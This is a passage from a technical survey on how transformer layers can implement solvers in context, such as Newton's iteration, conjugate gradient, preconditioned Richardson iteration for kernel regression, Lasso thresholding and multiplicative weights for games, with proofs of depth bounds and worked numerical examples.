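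Newton's iteration also produces a polynomial in S, but its degree roughly doubles at each step because the layers multiply stored matrices by each other. Linear attention could raise the degree slightly faster, by at most a factor of three per layer, because its update multiplies three quantities that depend on the tokens. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this limit to prove that computing an exact sum of L successive powers of a matrix requires about log₃ L layers. By a similar count, Giannou and colleagues find that two layers can reach A⁹ for a symmetric matrix A, while two Newton steps reach A⁷. A third-order version of Newton's iteration cubes the error at each step, but one layer cannot compute its first step, which already contains A⁵.

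The next table gives the number of layers that reduce the error to a thousandth for any eigenvalues within the range. The figures for Newton's iteration assume it starts from S/λ² and include Giannou and colleagues' three extra layers.

| κ of S | Gradient descent, best fixed step | Chebyshev step sizes | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 346 | 38 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 381 | 33 |

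### A series that works with causal attention

Repeated gradient steps on the labels do not work properly with causal attention. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by changing the query rather than the labels. The paper studies networks that predict the next element of a sequence, and so need a least-squares answer at every position.

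One gradient step from zero gives a prediction proportional to Σ_i y_i⟨x_i, x_q⟩. Replace x_q in this sum by z = A⁻¹x_q, with A = XᵀX + λI, and the sum becomes the exact ridge prediction. Finding z means solving the linear system Az = x_q, and the Neumann series gives the solution as a sum of powers:

A⁻¹x_q = x_q + (I − A)x_q + (I − A)²x_q + …

The Neumann series for A⁻¹x_q converges if the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 2, which rescaling can ensure. A linear attention layer can add one term with the update z ← z + (x_q − Az). The tokens keep the original inputs, so every position can solve its own system in parallel. After enough terms, one more layer takes the gradient step.

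The series is no faster than gradient descent. In the two-example problem, with λ = 0 and S divided by 4, the first three partial sums give the same predictions as one, two and three layers of gradient descent, because both methods use the same polynomial. To speed up the series, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues let the step size vary between layers and add a multiple of the previous change in z, which gives a form of Chebyshev iteration.

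### Computing the step sizes from the prompt

The conjugate gradient method chooses its own step sizes, so it does not need to know the eigenvalues in advance. It solves Aw = b for a symmetric matrix A with positive eigenvalues. Besides w, it keeps the residual r = b − Aw and a search direction p, which at first equals r. One iteration is:

- α = ‖r‖² / (pᵀAp)
- w ← w + αp
- r′ = r − αAp
- p ← r′ + (‖r′‖² / ‖r‖²) p, and r′ replaces r

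With exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs at most as many iterations as A has distinct eigenvalues. In the two-example problem, it starts from w = 0, with the residual r and search direction p both equal to (4, 3). The first step size is 25/73, or about 0.34, and gives w = (1.37, 1.03). The second is about 0.73 and gives the exact solution, (1, 3).

*NLAFormer* (Ma, Gao and Ng, 2025) constructs a transformer that runs this method. Each token except a blank first one holds a row of A and the matching entry of b. The last token also holds w, r and p. A preparation layer with four heads collects b and computes Aw for the starting guess, and its MLP block subtracts one from the other to get r and p. The network then repeatedly applies a second layer, with two heads, which performs one iteration each time. This layer's heads compute Ap and write it into the last token. Its MLP block can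 then do the rest of the iteration, which depends only on numbers in that token.

This takes one preparation layer and d passes through the looped layer for d unknowns, whatever the condition number. For regression, the network would also have to compute S from the examples first. The proof by Ma and colleagues relies on the theorem that a wide enough MLP can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but it doesn't bound the MLP's width or the error that builds up over the iterations. The divisions are particularly hard to approximate because both denominators approach zero as the method converges.

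### Proved lower bounds on depth

A better choice of weights might need less depth than these constructions. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved limits on depth that hold for every choice of weights. Their results apply to networks made only of linear or ReLU attention layers, on noiseless regression problems where the eigenvalues of S can lie anywhere between α and β.

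The depth must grow at least like √(β/α) if the layers can change the labels but not the inputs, as in von Oswald and colleagues' gradient step, and at least like log(β/α) if the layers can change everything. With fewer layers, the prediction is wrong by a fixed fraction of the correct value on at least one problem in the class.

The proof multiplies all the inputs and labels in a prompt by a number γ. This leaves the solution w unchanged, so the correct prediction stays the same. But the network's prediction is a polynomial in γ that is zero when γ = 0. To be accurate on all the rescaled prompts, the polynomial must rise from zero and then stay nearly constant over a long range, which requires a high degree. After L layers, the degree is at most 2L if the layers change only the labels, and at most 3ᴸ otherwise.

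Known solvers come close to both limits. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a network that changes only the labels, uses Chebyshev step sizes, and needs about √(β/α) ln(1/ε) layers. Newton's iteration matches the logarithmic limit. Layers that are allowed to change the inputs can also make the problem easier to solve. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) examines a trained linear transformer in which the median condition number falls from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

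The ratio β/α is a property of the whole set of prompts, and it can exceed the condition number of every system in that set. Suppose every prompt has S = sI, with s anywhere between 1 and 100. Each system has κ = 1, and one gradient step of size 1/s solves it. A network of attention layers with fixed weights still needs extra depth, because the same weights must work for every s. The conjugate gradient method computes the step size 1/s from the prompt and finishes in one iteration. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which do not cover networks whose MLP blocks or layer normalisation can divide.

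Gatmiry and colleagues used problems of this kind in their experiments, with ten-dimensional inputs, 20 examples and covariance sI. They drew s uniformly between 1 and an upper limit of 2, 4 or 8. The trained networks needed more layers to reach a low loss as the range widened.

### Trading depth for loops, tokens or width

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has few weights but takes as many sequential steps as a deep network. Newton's iteration suits this design because its update rule never changes. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a looped version by Fu and colleagues that needs only eight additional layers. Looping hurts gradient descent on the labels more, because it has to use the same step size every time, which makes its depth grow like β/α instead of √(β/α).

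In return, looping can make the solver more robust. Suppose training includes only S = I and S = 4I. Two separate layers with step sizes 1/4 and 1 solve both exactly, but they leave half the error on S = 2I and S = 3I. For S = 3I, the second layer doubles the error left by the first. A looped layer with step size 0.4, applied twice, leaves 36 per cent of the error on the training problems but only 4 per cent on the two in between. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a more general result. For some training distributions, separate layers can reach the lowest possible training loss and still have an error on slightly different problems that grows exponentially with depth. A looped network that minimises the training loss avoids this if training includes enough matrices with large eigenvalues in every direction. In their experiments, looped networks were more robust than networks with separate layers,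 and nearly as accurate on the training distribution.

A transformer can also take more steps by writing intermediate results into its prompt. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a network with one linear attention layer that has to output w. If the network must answer immediately, it can do no better than a single gradient step. If it can first output a series of estimates, each as a new token, it can take one gradient step per token and recover w almost exactly. The network still has only one layer, but each step requires another forward pass.

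A different kind of layer can also replace many ordinary ones. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer", which solves the ridge problem exactly at each position by updating the inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula. But it must process tokens one after another, which makes training slower on current hardware.

Width can't always make up for missing depth. For data whose eigenvalues fall off as a power law, and whose covariance is rotated from prompt to prompt, Bordelon and colleagues derive a loss of the form

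c₁t^(−a) + c₂N^(−b) + c₃L^(−c) + c₄P^(−e)

where t is the number of training steps, N the width, L the depth and P the number of examples. The depth term stays the same however wide the network is. With such data there are always some eigenvalues too small for the available number of steps, so the loss falls as a power of the depth and not exponentially.

Losses other than squared error can require very wide layers. For logistic regression, the matrix to invert changes at every step of Newton's method, and ReLU blocks have to approximate several nonlinear functions. Giannou and colleagues prove that the depth needed for an error of ε still grows only like log log(1/ε), but the width in their construction grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times the width.

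## What do softmax and the MLP blocks contribute?

The solvers described so far mostly use linear or ReLU attention, and several have no MLP blocks. Language models use softmax attention and put an MLP block in every layer. A softmax head can only output an average of the values, while a gradient step needs a sum in which some terms count negatively. The rescaling in softmax also discards the size of the sum, so the average alone doesn't show whether a token resembles many examples or only one.

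On the other hand, the exponential in softmax is nonlinear, which helps when the outputs are not a linear function of the inputs.

### Softmax weights as a measure of similarity

The Gaussian kernel measures how close two inputs are:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2v²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth v. If all inputs have length one, then ‖x − x′‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, x′⟩, so the kernel is proportional to the exponential of a scaled inner product, which is the kind of exponential softmax attention computes.

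Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, use this to interpret one softmax layer as one step of gradient descent for classification. Each example belongs to one of C classes, and its label y_i is a vector with a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere. The classifier gives every class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If all scores start at zero, each class has probability 1/C, and the first gradient step corrects the scores by y_i − 1/C for each example, weighted by the kernel. The 1/C part shifts all classes equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores for the query x_q are then

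(η/n) Σ_i K(x_i, x_q) y_i

where n is the number of examples and η the step size. Softmax attention computes the same sum divided by Σ_i K(x_i, x_q), up to a constant. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a step size that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query.

Suppose two examples of class A have kernel values of 0.9 and 0.6 with the query, and one example of class B has a value of 0.5. The class sums are 1.5 and 0.5, and softmax divides each by their total, 2, to give 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing every sum by the same number changes the confidence of the prediction but not which class is predicted. Dragutinović and colleagues report that trained softmax layers did better than linear ones on a difficult version of their task, and that the kernel's shape and the adaptive step size both mattered.

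This result covers a single step from zero. At a second step, the predicted probabilities would differ between examples, so the 1/C part would no longer cancel. The step size also depends on the query, so standard convergence proofs for gradient descent don't apply to a stack of such layers.

### Kernel ridge regression as a linear system

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, proved that a stack of softmax layers can converge, for regression instead of classification. Their task is kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve through the examples with a penalty on rough curves. The best curve is a sum of one kernel for each example:

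f(x) = Σ_i w_i K(x_i, x)

The coefficients w solve a linear system with one equation for each of the N examples:

(K + λI) w = y

K is the matrix of kernel values between the examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The prediction is nonlinear in the query, but finding w still means solving a linear system.

If the attention scores are −‖x_i − x_j‖²/2v², then softmax gives token i the weights

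K(x_i, x_j) / Σ_r K(x_i, x_r)

In matrix form this is D⁻¹K, where D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of K. Softmax therefore produces the kernel matrix with each row rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling does no harm if the whole system is rescaled in the same way, because D⁻¹(K + λI)w = D⁻¹y has the same solution. D⁻¹ then acts as a preconditioner. Richardson iteration is the simple rule w ← w + η(b − Aw) from the first section, and with this preconditioner it becomes

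w ← w + η (D⁻¹y − D⁻¹(K + λI)w)

Suppose the examples are x₁ = 0 with y₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 with y₂ = 3, and the bandwidth is such that K(x, x′) is 2 to the power −(x − x′)². Then K has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both row sums are 1.5, and the attention weights are 2/3 for a token itself and 1/3 for the other. With λ = 0.5 the solution is w = (0, 2). For the query x = 2, the kernel values are 1/16 and 1/2, so the correct prediction is 1. Starting from zero with η = 1, the iteration gives:

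| Steps | w | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 2) | 1.042 |
| 2 | (0, 1.778) | 0.889 |
| 3 | (0.074, 2) | 1.005 |

A single softmax layer that averages the labels would predict 2.78 for this query. Its weights have to sum to one even though the query lies outside the examples, so its prediction is an average of the labels 1 and 3 and can't be lower than 1.

### Attention for the matrix product, MLPs for the arithmetic

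Yan and colleagues build a network that runs this iteration with one softmax head per layer. Each token holds x_i, y_i, its coefficient w_i, the squared norm ‖x_i‖² and some working space, for a total of d + 11 entries with d-dimensional inputs. The squared norm is an added input feature that lets an inner product give a squared distance:

- Query: (x_i, ‖x_i‖², −1/2) / v
- Key: (x_j, −1/2, ‖x_j‖²) / v

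Their inner product is −‖x_i − x_j‖²/2v². If all inputs have the same norm, this extra feature is unnecessary.

The other addition is a dummy token at the start of the prompt, which recovers the row sums that softmax discards. In the first layer, its score with every example is 0, so its exponential is 1. If the dummy's value is 1 and all other values are 0, token i receives

k_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_j K(x_i, x_j))

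An MLP block then computes k_i/(1 − k_i), which equals one divided by the row sum. In the example above, k₁ is 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the block computes 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which is one divided by the row sum of 1.5.

Each step of the iteration takes two blocks. In the first, attention computes −D⁻¹Kw, and the MLP clears the result at the query token so that the query doesn't act as an example. The second block uses only its MLP, which multiplies λw_i by the stored reciprocal of the row sum and adds all the terms to w_i. An MLP can do this because it requires no data from other tokens.

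ReLU MLPs can't multiply exactly, but they can approximate the curve x² by straight segments, and a product is a difference of squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

One hundred hidden units are enough to approximate x² between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0001. In general, Yan and colleagues' construction uses a number of units proportional to 1/√ε to approximate each such curve with an error of at most ε. General-purpose approximation results, which also cover functions of many variables, would require about 1/ε² units.

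The theorem assumes bounded inputs and outputs, a fixed penalty per example λ₀ = λ/N, and a small enough step size. For a tolerance ε, there is then a transformer with

- one attention head per layer
- 2L + 5 blocks, where L grows like log(1/ε)
- MLP blocks whose width grows like √(N/ε)

whose prediction differs from exact kernel ridge regression by at most Cε. Three blocks prepare the row sums, each of the L steps takes two, and the last two compute the prediction. The constant C doesn't depend on N.

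These rates leave out a strong dependence on the penalty. The proof guarantees only that each step multiplies the error by about 1 − ηλ₀. In the experiments described below, the noise has standard deviation 0.05 and N is 40, so the best λ is 0.0025 and λ₀ is about 0.00006. The formula for L then gives more than 70,000 steps for ε = 0.01, and C exceeds ten million for outputs of size up to 1. At a fixed noise level, λ₀ shrinks as N grows, so the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to N. In practice, the prediction can become accurate much sooner, because the directions that converge slowly contribute little to it. The theorem shows that softmax layers can run a convergent solver, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of the depth required.

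### Probing trained networks for Richardson iteration

Yan and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers modeled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with eight heads per layer. For each prompt, they drew a random smooth function from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the kernel determines how similar the values at two inputs tend to be. Kernel ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance is the best possible predictor for this task. The inputs had five dimensions, and training used about 32 million prompts of up to 40 examples each.

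After training, they fitted a linear probe to each layer to read off a prediction, and compared the predictions with the successive steps of four classical solvers. Two of these, preconditioned Richardson iteration and the conjugate gradient method, solve the linear system. The other two, gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated version, minimise the regularised loss over w.

Richardson iteration matched the transformer most closely on all three input distributions. Its error fell smoothly, as the transformer's did from layer to layer. Conjugate gradient converged within a few steps, and the two gradient methods did not reach the transformer's accuracy within 200 steps. For each layer, the researchers found the solver step whose prediction errors were most similar to the layer's. With inputs on a sphere, the best-matching Richardson step number rose almost linearly from layer 2 to layer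 10 (R² = 0.976).

They conclude that the network is better described as a linear-system solver than as a gradient-based optimiser. However, this distinction depends on which variable the gradient refers to. Richardson iteration without the preconditioner is also gradient descent, but on the function f instead of the coefficients w. The comparison uses gradient descent on w, which is slower because it multiplies each correction by K once more and roughly squares the condition number. Its slowness is not evidence against gradient descent on f, which is the kind that Dragutinović and colleagues describe.

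Evidence for the preconditioner must come mostly from unevenly spread inputs. For 40 points placed at random on the sphere, the row sums typically vary by only about 7 per cent, so D⁻¹ does little more than change the step size.

Several ablations support the link to softmax and the Gaussian kernel:

- With linear attention, no single solver matched both the error curves and the steady progress through the layers.
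- With a different kernel, the arc-cosine kernel, Richardson iteration was the most similar solver in 7 of 12 layers instead of 11, and R² fell to 0.93.
- Networks with one, two, four or eight heads performed about equally well, which fits a construction that needs only one.
- In 24-layer networks Richardson iteration remained the best match, although the linear trend was clearest in the earlier layers.

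Another test changed the noise level in the prompts after training. The next table shows the errors for inputs on a sphere, divided by the error of exact kernel ridge regression with the best λ for each noise level.

| Noise in the test prompts | Trained transformer | Exact solution with the λ suited to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 0.05, as in training | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
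| 1 | 4.30 | 5.59 |

The transformer didn't adapt its penalty to the new noise level. At high noise, it did better than the exact solution with the old penalty, as expected from an iteration that stops early and so fits less of the noise. Yan and colleagues present this as a similarity in behaviour. The fixed penalty is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because training at a single noise level doesn't teach a network to adjust the penalty.

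The trained networks can't be copies of the construction. With 12 blocks, the construction can run only three steps. It also lets every example attend to all the others, whereas the trained networks use causal attention. If each example could attend only to earlier ones, the same updates would converge to the solution of a different system, in which half of K is missing. If the trained networks do run a form of Richardson iteration, they organise it differently.

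### Soft-thresholding for the Lasso

Some solvers need an operation that neither sums nor products can provide. The Lasso is a regression method for problems with many features of which only a few matter. It minimises

(1/2N) Σ_i (⟨u, x_i⟩ − y_i)² + λ Σ_k |u_k|

over the coefficients u. The penalty on absolute values sets many of them exactly to zero. A standard solver alternates a gradient step on the squared error with soft-thresholding, which moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount t and stops at zero. With t = 0.5, it turns 2 into 1.5, −1 into −0.5 and 0.3 into 0.

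Two ReLU functions compute this exactly:

S(u) = max(0, u − t) − max(0, −u − t)

Cheng, Guo and Hambly (2026), in *Transformers with Signatures*, use this in a transformer with causal softmax attention. Their inputs are paths, such as a stock's price over time, which they summarise by a list of integrals called the path's signature. Because this list can be long, they use the Lasso. In each layer, attention takes the gradient step, and the MLP block applies the soft-thresholding and then clips the coefficients to a fixed range. Thresholding and clipping together give a curve with four bends for each coefficient, and an MLP with 4P + 1 hidden units reproduces it exactly for P coefficients.

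The gradient step requires linear weights, so Cheng and colleagues make softmax behave almost linearly. They add an anchor token of zeros, whose score is always 0. Let r_i be the error on example i. One head gives the example the score −A + τr_i and the other −A − τr_i, with a large A and a small τ. The anchor then takes nearly all the weight, and the sum by which softmax divides stays close to 1. With A = 10 and 40 examples, the examples together receive only about 0.2 per cent of the weight. The difference between the two heads, multiplied by eᴬ/2τ, is approximately

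(exp(τr_i) − exp(−τr_i)) / 2τ ≈ r_i

For r_i = 2 and τ = 0.1 this gives 2.013. The anchor resembles Yan and colleagues' dummy token but has the opposite purpose, which is to make the row sums nearly constant so that the network can ignore them. The drawback is that rounding errors grow as τ shrinks, because the values have to be scaled up by eᴬ (about 22,000 here) and the result is a small difference between two larger numbers.

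The construction also needs on the order of 1/ε³ layers to get within ε of the lowest possible Lasso objective, on average over prompts, so halving ε takes about eight times as many layers. This is partly because the solver is slower when there are more features than examples. The squared error then doesn't curve upwards in every direction, so each step no longer removes a fixed fraction of the error.

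### Nonlinear terms in logistic regression

In logistic regression the labels are +1 or −1, and the model assigns probabilities to them. Given the current weights w, let p_i be the probability of the wrong label for example i:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(y_i⟨w, x_i⟩))

With a penalty μ‖w‖²/2, the gradient g and the matrix of second derivatives H are

g = −(1/n) Σ_i y_i p_i x_i + μw

H = (1/n) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ + μI

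Newton's method minimises this loss by subtracting a multiple of H⁻¹g from w at each step. Computing H⁻¹g means solving a linear system, which the network can do with the matrix iteration from the previous section. At w = 0, every p_i is 1/2, so all examples have the same weight in H, p_i(1 − p_i) = 0.25. In later steps, examples that the model classifies confidently have less weight. If p_i is 0.05, for example, the weight is 0.0475.

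Linear attention can form the sums over examples once it has these weights, but it can't compute the exponential in p_i. This is one of the nonlinear functions that the ReLU blocks of Giannou and colleagues approximate. The step size is another, because it depends on the current gradient:

η = 1 / (1 + √(gᵀH⁻¹g))

This damping makes the method converge from any starting point. While the square root is at least 1/4, each step lowers a rescaled version of the loss by at least 0.02. After that, each step roughly squares the error, so the depth grows only like log log(1/ε). The guarantee requires inputs of length at most one and a positive μ, which keeps the curvature from changing too abruptly between steps.

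The theorem's width of order 1/ε⁸ is an upper bound, so a narrower construction may exist. Giannou and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 40 layers on logistic regression. The trained networks did better than Newton's method over the first layers or steps, so they weren't just taking one Newton step per layer.

### Division by layer normalisation

The network of Hagiwara, which divides by layer normalisation instead of an MLP block, fits a line with a slope and an intercept to points (x_i, y_i). The least-squares prediction at the query u is

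ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, V is the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the outputs. The network has two attention layers and four entries per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second, attention produces a vector of the form (V, s, −s, −V), in which s is a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄). Because s is so small, the standard deviation of the four entries is almost exactly V/√2, and layer normalisation divides by it. With V = 2 and s = 0.01, the second entry becomes 0.00707, which is √2 × 0.01/2. A fixed rescaling at the output then gives the prediction.

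The first version of this construction needs a long prompt because the averages also include the query. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* removes this requirement with a mask that excludes the query.

To test whether training produces this solution, Hagiwara trained ten networks of the same size for each version. Each prompt had 50 examples, and the training target was the least-squares prediction. A penalty on some weights encouraged simple solutions. If a network divides the way the construction does, 1/V should correlate strongly with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer normalisation. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs for each version.

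The other runs also learned the task. Without the mask, the most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51. With the mask, the most accurate network had a correlation of 0.97 and an error of 0.00006, but another with a correlation of 0.46 had an error of only 0.00009. The same small architecture can therefore compute nearly the same prediction in several ways, and training doesn't consistently produce the one in the construction.

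The best masked network's output followed the least-squares formula almost perfectly, but even this network differed from the construction. It combined contributions from all the tokens, while the construction reads the prediction from the query token alone. Some of these contributions contained terms that are not in the formula, which cancelled in the sum. The network's size may also have favoured a closed-form solution, since two layers allow few gradient steps.

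## How can a stack of layers find the equilibrium of a two-player game?

Gradient descent reaches a minimum because every small enough step goes downhill, but the two sides of a min-max problem share no downhill direction. On f(x, y) = xy, the example from the first section, simultaneous steps by x and y lead away from the saddle point at (0, 0). With step size 0.5, the update is

x ← x − 0.5y, y ← y + 0.5x

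This simultaneous descent-ascent moves the pair from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and the squared distance from the saddle point grows from 2 to 2.5. With step size η, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². This factor is more than 1 for every η, so smaller steps only slow the drift outwards.

The extragradient method looks ahead first. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and uses them to move from the original point. The trial point here is (0.5, 1.5), so the actual step goes from (1, 1) to

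(1 − 0.5 × 1.5, 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = (0.25, 1.25)

The squared distance falls to 1.625. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1. After ten steps with η = 0.5, the squared distance is 0.25 with extragradient and 18.6 with plain descent-ascent.

### Quadratic saddle points as linear systems

Suppose f is quadratic:

f(x, y) = ½xᵀPx + xᵀBy − ½yᵀRy − cᵀx − dᵀy

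where P and R are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. At a saddle point both gradients are zero, which gives

Px + By = c

Bᵀx − Ry = d

This is a linear system Az = b, with z = (x, y), b = (c, d) and A = [P, B; Bᵀ, −R]. The matrix in regression has no negative eigenvalues, but here A has both positive and negative ones. For f = xy they are 1 and −1. The update z ← z + η(b − Az) multiplies the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 by 1 + η at each step, so the iteration diverges.

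Descent-ascent applies the same rule after reversing the sign of the second equation, which changes the matrix to J = [P, B; −Bᵀ, R]. For f = xy, the eigenvalues of J are i and −i. For each eigenvalue μ, a plain step multiplies the error by 1 − ημ, which has size √(1 + η²). The factor for extragradient is 1 − ημ + η²μ². Two plain steps with real step sizes can't reproduce this factor, because each would increase the error, while extragradient can reduce it. The solver therefore has to store the original point while it evaluates the trial point.

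A transformer with linear attention can carry out each extragradient step in two layers. Token i holds row i of J, the matching entry of the right-hand side, a unit vector that marks position i, and copies of z and the trial point. The first layer multiplies each row by z, subtracts the result from the right-hand side, and writes the trial point into the coordinates reserved for it. The second layer does the same calculation with the trial point in place of z and adds the result to z. This is a derivation from the algebra of the regression layers, and it shows only that suitable weights exist.

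Some of the regression solvers also work without a look-ahead. For example, (x − 1)(y − 3) has its saddle point where y = 3 and x = 1. As regression examples, these equations become the input (0, 1) with output 3 and the input (1, 0) with output 1. Gradient descent on their squared errors finds (1, 3) in one step of size 1. In general, this approach squares the system's condition number. Newton's iteration also works if it starts from a small multiple of A, because its first error matrix then depends on A², whose eigenvalues are all positive when A is invertible. The conjugate gradient method can fail. For f = xy − x, its first search direction is p = (1, 0), and computing the first step size means dividing by pᵀAp, which is zero.

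Games in which players choose probabilities are harder, because probabilities can't be negative. At the equilibrium some moves may have probability zero, and writing down the right linear system requires knowing which ones.

### Multiplicative weights and average play

Let L be a table of losses, with a row for each move of the first player and a column for each move of the second. The second player gains whatever the first loses. If x and y are their probabilities, the expected loss is xᵀLy. In the multiplicative weights method, each player keeps a running total for every move, showing how that move would have done against the opponent's strategies so far. The next strategies are

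x = softmax(−η × total losses), y = softmax(η × total gains)

For the first player, this is the same as multiplying each move's probability by exp(−η × loss) in every round, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. They stay positive, so they need no further correction.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they differ. At the equilibrium, both play heads half the time. If both start with a 60 per cent chance of heads, one step with η = 0.5 moves them to about 55 and 65 per cent, a pair further from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the logarithms of the players' odds follow almost the same rule as descent-ascent on xy, so the strategies spiral outwards. But each player's chance of heads is sometimes above one half and sometimes below it, and these deviations largely cancel in the average.

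Regret makes this precise. It measures how much worse a sequence of decisions did than the best fixed decision in hindsight. Over T rounds, the two players' regrets are

R₁ = Σ_t x_tᵀLy_t − min over x of Σ_t xᵀLy_t

R₂ = max over y of Σ_t x_tᵀLy − Σ_t x_tᵀLy_t

The losses from actual play cancel when the regrets are added. Dividing by T and writing x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies gives

(max over y of x̄ᵀLy) − (min over x of xᵀLȳ) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

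The left side is the equilibrium gap of the average strategies. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, this gap shrinks to zero. The argument doesn't guarantee this for the last pair of strategies.

If each player has m moves and losses lie between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights can keep each player's regret over T steps below a constant times √(T ln m), so the gap falls like 1/√T. With five moves per player and η = √(ln m / T), the standard bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 800 steps and at most 0.01 after about 80,000.

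### Five layers for each step

Shi and colleagues construct transformer layers that carry out multiplicative weights. The token for the current state of the game holds the loss tables, the running totals, both strategies and the running average of play. One step takes five layers:

- Layer 1 computes the expected loss of every move, with one attention head per move. The head's query is the opponent's strategy and its key is the move's row or column in the loss table. The MLP block adds the results to the totals.
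- Layers 2 and 3 turn the totals into new strategies, one player at a time. Their MLP blocks use softmax as the activation function.
- Layer 4 clears the constants that softmax leaves in other tokens and replaces the old strategies with the new ones.
- Layer 5 multiplies the players' probabilities for each pair of moves, with one head per pair, and adds the products to the running average.

The attention itself uses ReLU. Another five layers with the same weights perform the next step. By the bound above, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 in a game with five moves per player would take about 4,000 layers, and halving the gap would take four times as many. Gradient descent for regression, by contrast, needs only a fixed number of extra layers each time it halves its error.

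### Learning an unknown game from the prompt

In Shi and colleagues' main setting, two players play a Markov game that they don't know in advance. At each step they move simultaneously, and the current state and their two moves determine the reward and the next state. They play G episodes of H steps each, and the prompt records these episodes.

In the centralised version, one transformer chooses both players' moves by running an algorithm called VI-ULCB. It estimates the rewards and transitions from the history, then computes an optimistic table of values for each player, which encourages the players to try moves they have rarely used. Because the two tables differ, the game they define is no longer exactly zero-sum, and finding its Nash equilibrium could be computationally very hard. The transformer therefore uses multiplicative weights to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a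 joint distribution over pairs of moves from which neither player gains by committing in advance to a single move. The transformer's total depth grows in proportion to GHS, where S is the number of states.

In the decentralised version, each player has a separate transformer that receives only that player's moves and rewards. Each transformer runs V-learning, which also builds strategies from a softmax of accumulated losses. Since a player learns the loss only for the move it made, the algorithm divides this loss by roughly the probability of that move, so that rarely chosen moves count for more when they occur. Shi and colleagues' theorem assumes that some layers can divide exactly, and they show that an MLP can approximate the division as closely as desired.

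The V-learning construction also has to compute its value estimates in order, because each one depends on earlier ones, so its depth grows with the number of rounds T = GH. The regression constructions that process all examples at once don't need extra layers for a longer prompt.

To connect the constructions with training, Shi and colleagues consider a transformer that learns to imitate one of these algorithms from N recorded games. If both players have m moves, then for V-learning the expected equilibrium gap in a new game from the same distribution is at most a constant times

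√(H⁵Sm ln(SmT)/G) + THS √(ln(TSC/δ)/N)

where C measures the size of the class of networks, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the error V-learning itself leaves after G episodes. The second comes from imperfect imitation, and it shrinks with more training games. For VI-ULCB, the first term contains H⁴S²m² instead of H⁵Sm, so it grows faster with the number of moves. Both results assume that training finds the weights that best fit the recorded moves.

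The experiments used small networks with two layers and four heads, modelled on GPT-2. In the decentralised test, players with five moves each played a matrix game for 3,000 rounds. The training data came from EXP3, which is essentially V-learning with a single state and one step per episode. In the centralised test, the players played Markov games with four states and two steps per episode for 300 episodes. Networks trained on 20 games had smaller gaps than those trained on 10. Over ten new games, the gap of the networks trained on 20 games fell during play and stayed close to that of the algorithm they imitated.

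These results are encouraging, but the theory explains little of them. In the matrix-game test, the factor T/√N in the second term is about 670, far above the largest possible gap of 1. The construction is also far larger than the trained networks. For the Markov games, it would need 300 multiplicative-weights updates for each of eight combinations of state and game step, or about 12,000 layers instead of two. The trained networks must therefore imitate the algorithm with less computation. They could also have used a shortcut: only the rewards changed between the Markov games, so a network could store the transitions in its weights.

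### Training a layer to have low regret

When the game is played repeatedly, the transformer can run one iteration per round instead of one per layer, so each forward pass only has to produce the next strategy. The multiplicative weights algorithm computes that strategy from the sum of past losses, which a single attention layer can compute for a history of any length.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* that a network can learn such a rule without examples of good moves. They train it on a regret loss designed to approximate the worst regret over all sequences of losses. In its simplest form, however, the regret loss is the average squared regret over random sequences. They proved that for one layer of linear attention, every global minimum of this simplest form gives the same output. At these minima, the layer gives every past loss vector the same attention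 weight, so it multiplies the sum of past losses by a fixed matrix.

If the coordinates of the loss vectors are uncorrelated, this output is an instance of follow-the-regularised-leader, which chooses the strategy that minimises the total past loss plus a penalty. A penalty on the squared length of the strategy gives −η times the sum of past losses, moved back to the nearest allowed point if it is too long. A penalty that favours evenly spread probabilities gives multiplicative weights.

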